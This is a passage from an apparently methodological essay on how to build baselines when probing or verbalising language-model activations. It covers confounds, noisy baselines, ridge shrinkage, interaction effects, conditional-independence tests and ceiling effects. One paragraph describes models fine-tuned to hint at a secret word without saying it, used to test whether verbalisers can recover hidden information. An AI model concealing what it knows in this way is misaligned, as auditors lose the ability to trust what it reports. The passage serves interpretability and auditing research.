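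Kazei asked a similar question with four baselines: word counts, simple numerical features of the text, those features plus the subject area, and all of that plus the category. The category roughly indicates difficulty, since Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62% of the well-known questions, 33% of the obscure ones and 20% of those about events after the cutoff. Each probe has to beat the best of the four baselines.

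| Target and model | Gain over the best baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct or not, Qwen3-1.7B | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, obscure questions only, Qwen3-1.7B | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, Qwen3-1.7B | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, Gemma 2 2B | +16.3 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, Llama 3.2 3B | +2.2 |

The gains for correctness are within the variation between folds. The probe's score is also the best of 29 layers, which favours it slightly, so a gain of a couple of points is not evidence that the representation adds anything beyond the baseline. For refusal, the gains on Qwen and Gemma are much larger. Kazei argues that this is expected because the computation that produces a refusal has to encode it somewhere, whereas the model need not represent correctness, which depends on how the answer relates to the world.

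The explanation also limits what the refusal gain means. The direction Qwen's probe uses corresponds most strongly to the word "as", and almost all of Qwen's refusals open with "As of my knowledge cutoff". The probe reads the last layer, one step before the model produces its first word. A baseline that included the model's probabilities for the first word might remove most of the gain, though the representation itself produces those probabilities.

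The gain for correctness isn't always small, either. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, it was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 24.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. A larger Qwen model gained only 5.8, so size doesn't explain the difference. Kazei notes that Llama's developers trained it to refuse questions it tended to get confidently wrong, and found no mention of similar training in the reports on the other two models.

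### When the probe has inputs of its own

If a probe receives inputs besides the activations under study, the baseline must include those inputs too. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, looked for signs that a language model represents the option it doesn't take. Gemma-4-31B chose between two actions, each leading through its own branch of states to a reward. The target was a particular state on the branch the model rejected.

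The first choice of target, the final state of the rejected branch, failed before any probing because in all 300 pilot cases it was the state with the smallest reward printed in the prompt. With an earlier state as the target, a preregistered probe got both members right in 2.0% of 293 matched pairs. Guessing would give 2.8%, and a baseline using text features and the model's choice got 19.5%.

The probe compared the activations before the answer with a vector, called a key, for each candidate state. The original keys were static embeddings, and with them the probe couldn't identify even the states named in the prompt. Sion therefore replaced them with activations recorded where the model read each state's name, and paired accuracy rose to about 69%. But the model had been reading the description of the branches when it produced those activations, so the new keys may already contain the target.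 In some settings, the keys and the model's choice alone were enough to identify other states perfectly.

The task also allowed an answer by elimination, because only two states were at the relevant depth, one on each branch. A control that identified the state on the chosen branch and picked the other got 82% of pairs right, more than the probe.

Sion then redesigned the experiment so that the extra inputs could not help. In each new pair, the model's choice and the two relevant keys were bit-for-bit identical, but the correct state differed. A decoder with only those inputs gives the same answer for both members of a pair and is right at most once, so its accuracy can't exceed 50%. The full probe reached 52.1% (p = 0.18), although it passed two tests of whether it could read states from the chosen branch.

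When the keys could differ between the members of a pair, accuracy was 70.3%. The best control that lacked the full combination of activations and keys reached 51.7%, so the keys alone don't seem to explain this result. But Sion ran that comparison after seeing the data and didn't separately check how well the controls could perform on these pairs.

### Do descriptions of activations say more than the text?

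A verbaliser is a language model that receives another model's activations and describes them in words. Readers can easily mistake its output for a report on the other model's internal state, so the whole-input baseline matters most for verbalisers.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two such methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the verbaliser as it processes a prompt, with no training. LIT trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations. In six tasks from earlier research, such as naming a country's currency, the researchers compared both methods with the same language model given the original text and the question. These are the average accuracies:

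| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The activations did not help beyond the text. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations and answered the questions from the reconstruction. This did about as well as LIT on most tasks, so a verbaliser could succeed by recovering the input and answering from its own knowledge.

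To separate the two models' knowledge, they trained the target model on biographies of invented people with invented attributes. Both verbalisation methods then scored zero. When they trained the verbaliser on the same kind of biographies, accuracies rose to between 0.15 and 0.47. But they rose about as much when the target model had never seen the biographies and its activations could not have contained the facts, so the verbaliser was supplying the facts from its own knowledge.

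That result doesn't apply to every verbaliser. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Three versions of one model, each with a different word, received identical text, and a verbaliser trained only on the original model gave three different answers. Reconstructing the text can't explain the differences, because the text was the same each time. This doesn't contradict the proof that conditional information is zero, because that proof holds the network fixed, whereas here the representation depends on the weights as well as the text.

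Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied verbalisers trained to describe an activation so that another model can reconstruct it from the description. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen received either the text or descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random points. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the request.

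The descriptions therefore add a lot when Qwen is the baseline reader. But Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, was much more accurate from the text alone than Qwen was with either input. The text therefore contained the information in a form that Qwen could not use when asked directly. This is still useful for auditing Qwen, because it suggests that the model detects attributes it doesn't report. The activations are unnecessary, however, if the goal is only to identify the writer's native language, since the stronger model can do that better from the text.

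Predicting a model's behaviour is a harder test, because the answer is a fact about the model. Bazzani and Mossing cite an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues on predicting whether editing a prompt would change what a model did. Several activation-based methods, including verbalisers of this type, did no better than a baseline that read only the transcript.

### Nested baselines

Each baseline answers a different question, so it is more informative to report several, each including everything in the previous one. For a correctness probe, the first might include length and token confidence. The second would add difficulty and subject, the third the network's state at the end of the prompt, and the fourth the predictions of a trained reader of the same text. People who consider difficulty part of the target can use the gain over the first baseline, and those who don't can use the gains over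 later ones.

The chain rule shows how to interpret a fall in the gain. If B₁ is the smaller baseline and B₂ is what the larger one adds,

I(R;Y|B₁) − I(R;Y|B₁,B₂) = I(B₂;Y|B₁) − I(B₂;Y|B₁,R)

The left side is the fall in the representation's gain. The right side is what the new features add without the representation minus what they add with it, so it measures how much the two overlap. The same arithmetic works for any score. In Kirin's second set, the question features raised AUROC by 0.151 without the hidden states and by 0.051 with them, so the gain from the hidden states fell by 0.100. This doesn't mean that two thirds of what the hidden states contain is difficulty, and Kirin doesn't claim that it does. The fall can also be negative, because a larger baseline sometimes makes the representation more useful, as in the coin example.

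Nested baselines give researchers more results to choose from, which is a reason to fix the baselines before seeing any results. Otherwise, researchers could keep adding features until a gain disappears, or stop just before it does, depending on the result they want. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* avoided this by fixing its baseline, features and success criterion before any evaluation on the test problems. The baseline included the problem's difficulty level and topic, five simple statistics of its text, and which model was answering. Adding 15 signals from the first 512 tokens raised AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85, a gain of 0.026 with an interval of −0.054 to 0.167. The interval includes both zero and moderate gains, so the result neither establishes a gain nor rules one out.

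The plan should also say which comparison decides the result. Kazei uses the best of four baselines for each target, and Sion requires the probe to beat all four baselines in the main test. The plan should include a rule about target leaks too, because otherwise a researcher could dismiss any inconvenient baseline as a leak after seeing its score.

Kirin fixed the analysis of the second set in advance, but the code did not fix how the questions were split into cross-validation folds, which depended on how the computer broke ties. Across 31 random ways of breaking ties, the gain over the question features stayed between 0.052 and 0.064, but its interval excluded zero in only 16.

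## When the adjustment gives the wrong number

The measured gain can be misleading even when researchers agree on the confound. For example, when the confound is question difficulty, a rating or success rate measures it with some error, and adjusting for a noisy measurement removes only part of the confound.

### Measurement error in the baseline

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, both of which rise in hot weather. Over 120 days, the two correlate at 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature correctly reduces this to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt leaves 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions, a spurious correlation remained after adjusting for the ratings 92% of the time.

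The ratings had a reliability of 0.4, where reliability is the share of a measurement's variance that comes from the thing it is supposed to measure. Even a much better baseline leaves a lot of the confound behind. Suppose the confound C correlates 0.8 with both R (here a single number) and Y, and nothing else connects them. R and Y then correlate 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and adjusting for C would bring this to zero. The baseline B is C plus random noise, with a reliability of 0.7. The noise multiplies both of B's correlations by √0.7, so their product is 0.7 × 0.64 = 0.448. This gives

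partial correlation = (0.64 − 0.448) / (1 − 0.448) = 0.35

gain in R-squared = (0.64 − 0.448)² / (1 − 0.448) = 0.067

Both should be zero. The same calculation for other reliabilities gives:

| Reliability of B | R-squared of B alone | Partial correlation | Spurious gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.067 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.198 |

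The gain of 0.067 over B is correct. R improves the prediction because it is a second noisy measurement of C, so the gain does not show that R adds anything beyond the confound.

More data makes this mistake more likely, because the estimate gets closer to 0.35 and the test rejects zero more often. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's settings, with 3,000 observations and modest correlations of 0.3, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 16% when reliability is 0.8 and 48% when it is 0.4. Probing experiments often have tens of thousands of examples, so a narrow interval around a small gain does little to rule out this mistake.

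Success rates from a few attempts are fairly noisy measures of difficulty. If the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a rate estimated from n attempts has reliability n / (n + 2), which is 0.67 for four attempts, 0.83 for ten and 0.95 for forty. These attempts should be separate from the ones the probe has to predict, so that the target doesn't leak into the difficulty measure. Prompt length is probably a much worse measure of difficulty, and its errors aren't random, so the formula is only a rough guide there.

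The error usually makes the gain too large. It can also hide a real contribution if that contribution and the correlation the confound produces have opposite signs and partly cancel.

A sensitivity analysis shows how much the result depends on reliability. The researcher assumes a value, divides the product of B's two correlations by it, and recalculates. In the example, an assumed reliability of 0.7 gives the right answer, since 0.448 / 0.7 = 0.64. Assuming 0.8 gives a partial correlation of 0.18, and assuming 0.6 gives −0.42. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend trying a range of values when there is only one measurement of the confound. *The new accounting for expected adjusted effect test (AEAE test)* proposes a related check, which compares the adjusted effect with the value expected from confounding instead of with zero.

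With several measurements of the same confound, a structural equation model can estimate their reliability from the data. Westfall and Yarkoni applied such models to two personality questionnaires that both measure three traits, such as extraversion. In ordinary regressions, each questionnaire's score for a trait often predicted behaviour beyond the other's score, but this almost never happened in the structural equation models.

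The most direct check is to build the baseline another way and see whether the gain changes. Nadolskis, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2026), in *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts*, predicted the brain responses of two people who had each viewed 10,000 photographs. They measured how much visual features improved the predictions beyond a text embedding of a description of the photograph. In regions that respond to places, visual features added more beyond a ten-word caption than beyond a 41-word narrative, by 0.012 for one person and 0.015 for the other (in correlation, relative to the highest value the noise allows). When they joined four captions together to match the narrative's length, keeping the photographs, brain data and visual features the same, the difference reversed to −0.031 and −0.023.

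Measurement error may explain part of this. Averaging the embeddings of several random ten-word samples from a narrative closed about three quarters of the gap between one sample and the full text, which is consistent with each sample being a noisy measurement. But Nadolskis and colleagues point out that several samples also cover more of the content, and their data can't separate the two explanations.

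### When the joint probe barely uses the baseline

A joint probe can make little use of an excellent baseline because the usual ridge penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the squared error. Using a single baseline feature requires one large weight, which incurs a large penalty. Using information shared by a hundred similar activations requires only a hundred small weights, whose squares add up to a hundredth as much.

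Suppose one baseline feature explains half of the variance in the target and is unrelated to the activations. There are 1,000 examples, and every feature has a variance of 1. The penalty then multiplies the feature's weight by 1,000 / (1,000 + λ). If λ is 1,000, the weight halves, and the feature explains 0.375 of the variance instead of 0.5. If λ is 9,000, it explains only 0.095. A probe on the baseline alone would need almost no penalty and would score 0.5, so at λ = 1,000 the activations must explain more than 0.125 of the variance to show any gain.

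Using the same heavy penalty for both probes can cause the opposite error. The baseline probe then scores 0.375 too. If the activations include nine copies of the baseline feature, the joint probe can spread the weight over ten features and score 0.496, a gain of 0.12 even though the activations contain nothing new.

Compression can discard the baseline even more thoroughly. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin originally put 24,576 activations and four surface features together through principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. If all 24,580 features had equal variance, the four surface features would account for only 0.016% of the total, so the leading directions would give them little weight. In the first 170 logic questions, the surface features kept 0.011% of the weight.

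The joint probe therefore scored the same as the activations alone, to three decimal places in several comparisons. The apparent conditional gain was in effect the difference between the score from the activations alone and the score from the surface features alone, which tends to be smaller than a true conditional gain. Kirin fixed this by compressing only the activations and adding the surface features afterwards.

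Banded ridge regression solves the penalty problem by giving each group of features its own λ. It chooses the weights that minimise

‖Y − Bw − Rv‖² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂‖v‖²

where w holds the baseline's weights and v the activations' weights. Cross-validation selects λ₁ and λ₂. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, show that this is equivalent to rescaling each group and then applying a common penalty. The same equivalence means that the units of the baseline matter under a common penalty. Prompt length in thousands of words needs a weight a thousand times larger than length in words, and so incurs a much heavier penalty, unless the researcher standardises it.

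If a group of features doesn't help, cross-validation can give it such a large penalty that it effectively drops out. Many studies nevertheless use one penalty for all groups, as *Neural encoding of linguistic features during natural sentence reading* notes of earlier work on predicting brain activity.

To check for unequal shrinkage, a researcher can shuffle the activations among the examples and refit the joint probe. The shuffled activations carry no information about the labels, so the joint probe should score the same as the baseline alone. Any shortfall measures how much the extra inputs lower the score through shrinkage and overfitting.

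### Interaction and suppression

Even without a penalty, a linear joint probe can miss information that only B and R together provide. In the two-coin example, Y is the exclusive-or of B and R (1 when they differ and 0 when they match), and the probe recovers none of the 1 bit. Any weighted sum of B and R has the same average over the two cases where they differ, (0, 1) and (1, 0), as over the two where they match, so no threshold can separate the differing cases from the matching ones.

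The measured gain is too small when a linear probe misses an interaction between the baseline B and the representation R. Suppose both are 0 or 1, and the label Y equals R when B is 0 and the opposite of R when B is 1. Then Y = B + R − 2BR, so a linear probe can predict Y if the product BR is added as an input. With thousands of activations there are too many products, and it is often easier to fit a separate linear probe for each value of B. In this example, both probes would be perfect.

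Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to describe such cases. Unique information about the target is available from one source but not the other. Redundant information is available from either source, and synergistic information only from the two together. In these terms,

I(R;Y) = unique to R + redundant

I(B;Y) = unique to B + redundant

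I(R;Y|B) = unique to R + synergistic

*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) gives an example with 1 bit of each kind. The target consists of three fair coins, and a fourth coin is noise. R records the first coin, the second coin, and whether the third matches the noise. B records the second coin and the noise. The first coin is unique to R, the second is redundant, and the third can be determined only by combining R and B.

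In this example, R alone provides 2 bits and B alone provides 1, so the separate comparison gives 1 bit, while the conditional information is 2 bits. Subtracting the second equation above from the first shows that the separate comparison equals the information unique to R minus the information unique to B, with no synergy term, which is why the two values differ.

The equations hold under several definitions, but the split between unique and synergistic information depends on the definition. Williams and Beer start from redundancy, which they define as the least information that either source gives about each value of the target, averaged over the values. Halder and colleagues use a later definition that starts from unique information, defined as the smallest value of I(R;Y|B) across all joint distributions that preserve how R relates to Y and how B relates to Y. Suppose the target is a pair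 of independent fair coins, with R recording one and B the other. R's contribution is 1 bit of unique information under the later definition, but 1 bit of synergy under Williams and Beer's.

A linear probe can succeed even when the synergistic part is large. In the noun and verb example, both definitions classify the entire gain of 0.2 bits as synergy, yet a linear probe recovers all of it. Neither definition depends on how B and R relate to each other, so neither reflects the fact that R is informative for exactly the words that B leaves undecided. Fitting a probe with interactions is a better test of whether a linear one has missed anything.

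Suppression is a different kind of interaction, in which R improves the prediction by cancelling noise in the baseline. Suppose B = Y + N, where N is independent noise with the same variance as Y, and R = N. R alone gives an R-squared of 0 and B alone gives 0.5, but together they give 1, because B − R = Y. A model's token confidence might reflect both whether an answer is right and how unusual its wording is. Activations that encoded only how unusual the wording is would then improve the prediction of correctness when added to confidence.

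The gain in prediction is real, but it would overstate what the activations encode about correctness. Scoring the activations alone shows this, because they would score at chance. Inspecting the weights doesn't, because a feature's weight can have the opposite sign from its correlation with the target. Dupré la Tour and colleagues give the example of two features, u − v and 2v − u, whose sum is the target v. If u and v are independent with equal variance, the first feature has a correlation of −0.71 with the target but a weight of +1.

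### Testing for conditional independence

A small gain could also be due to chance. To rule this out, a researcher has to reject the hypothesis that Y and R are independent given B. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no test can do this without further assumptions when B is continuous. If a test gives a false positive at most 5% of the time for every distribution of the data in which Y and R are independent given B, it will also detect real dependence at most 5% of the time, however large the sample.

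*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Let D be the thirtieth decimal digit of B, and let R and Y each equal D plus their own random noise. R and Y are strongly correlated, and nothing about B seems to explain the correlation. But B determines D, so R adds no information about Y beyond what B already contains. Shah and Peters's proof generalises this example. For any data in which R does add something, they construct a nearly identical distribution in which the distant digits of B contain a copy of R. A test that rejects in the first case will also wrongly reject in the second, where R adds nothing.

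The theorem doesn't apply when B takes only a few values. A researcher can then run an ordinary independence test within each value and combine the results, which is one reason to prefer discrete strata. For a continuous baseline such as prompt length, the researcher needs an assumption, most often that B affects the other variables smoothly enough for a regression to learn the effect.

Shah and Peters build a test on that assumption, the generalised covariance measure. It works as follows when R is a single number, such as the output of a probe trained on separate data:

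1. Regress R on B and Y on B, using any suitable method.
2. For each example, multiply the two residuals.
3. Divide the average product by its standard error.

If Y and R are independent given B, the result approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. This mainly requires the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of examples. Neither regression has to be very accurate, because the bias depends on the product of their errors.

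The test can still give false positives and false negatives. A false positive can occur when both regressions miss the same part of B's influence, because that part stays in both residuals and makes them correlate. He, Pogodin and colleagues identify such regression errors as a main cause of false positives in a wider family of tests. Refitting with a more flexible regression is a sensible check, as it was for residual probes.

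False negatives occur when positive and negative dependences cancel. In the exclusive-or example, the product of the residuals is +1/4 whenever B is 0 and −1/4 whenever B is 1, so its average is zero. A weighted version of the test can detect the dependence by reversing the sign for one value of B. But He, Pogodin and colleagues found that tuning their tests to be more sensitive in this way also tends to produce more false positives.

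The conditional randomisation test, from *Panning for Gold* (2016), avoids both regressions but requires the distribution of R for each value of B. The researcher draws a new R for every example from that distribution, without looking at Y, and recomputes the gain. After K repetitions, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of simulated gains at least as large as the real one) / (K + 1)

If R adds nothing to B, the real R is one more draw from the same distribution, so its gain is equally likely to have any rank among the gains. This is true for any probe and any relation between B and Y. The test can require a lot of computation, because each repetition may need a new probe and a p-value as low as 0.01 takes at least 99 repetitions.

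Nobody knows the distribution of activations given the length of a natural text. But if the baseline is the question itself, a researcher can sample exactly from the distribution of activations given that question by running the model on it again. Shuffling within strata is a similar method that takes less compute. The study of patched reasoning states used this method, shuffling the labels among the states at each position.

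All these tests check whether R adds anything to B as measured. If B is a noisy measure of the confound, a valid test will still correctly reject the null hypothesis, because R does add something to B.

### Intervals and negative gains

A conditional gain is the difference between two probes' scores on the same examples, so a sample with unusually easy examples tends to raise both scores. A paired bootstrap accounts for this by resampling the examples with replacement, rescoring both probes on each resample, and measuring the spread of the differences. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.03 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the gain has a standard error of 0.013. Treating the scores as independent would give 0.042, which could hide a real gain.

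Treating answers to the same question as independent makes the interval too narrow. If each question contributes four answers whose scores correlate 0.5, the standard error of an average is 1.6 times what it would be if the scores were uncorrelated. Kirin therefore resamples whole questions and uses the same draws for both probes. The number of examples of the rarer outcome also matters. On one set of school mathematics problems, Kirin's model was right so often that the held-out data included only 21 wrong answers, fewer than the minimum of 30 set in advance.

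Resampling the test examples also leaves out variation from training. Nadolskis and colleagues drew 1,000 paired samples of photographs but did not refit their models, so their intervals apply only to those fits. Refitting on different training samples or folds would show how much the gain varies. Kirin's 31 ways of breaking ties show that such variation can determine whether an interval excludes zero.

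Estimated gains are often negative even though the theory rules this out, usually because the joint probe has overfitted. Kirin's probe chose the correct answer from two answers to the same question 74% of the time, but only 69% when it also had the baseline features. Separate penalties don't fully prevent this. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) points out that banded regression can keep a group of features because it helps on validation data, even though it lowers the test score.

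These violations indicate the size of the estimation error. Hewitt and colleagues' sentiment results for ELMo's first layer violated the theory by about 0.01 bits, so differences of that size between their other sentiment results deserve little weight.

Replacing negative gains with zero (clipping) biases averages upwards. If the true gain is zero and the standard error is 0.02, clipping raises the average estimate from zero to 0.008. Garg leaves slightly negative floors unclipped because noise around a true value of zero should fall on both sides. Reporting the best of many layers creates a larger bias. With 29 independent layers, the highest estimate would be about two standard errors above the truth, or 0.04 here, although the bias is smaller for real layers because they are similar to each other. Choosing the layer on separate data removes this bias.

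### Ceiling effects in accuracy

A representation can add information without changing accuracy, because accuracy changes only when the probe's top choice changes. Suppose 90% of answers are correct and the baseline gives every answer a 90% chance of being correct. The representation splits the answers into two equal groups, one 99% correct and the other 81% correct. The best guess is still "correct" for every answer, so accuracy stays at 90%. But the remaining uncertainty falls from 0.47 bits to 0.39, and the AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.75.

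Scoring the same predictions by cross-entropy or AUROC shows what accuracy misses here. Neither metric removes the ceiling, so researchers still have to compare the gain with how much improvement was possible.
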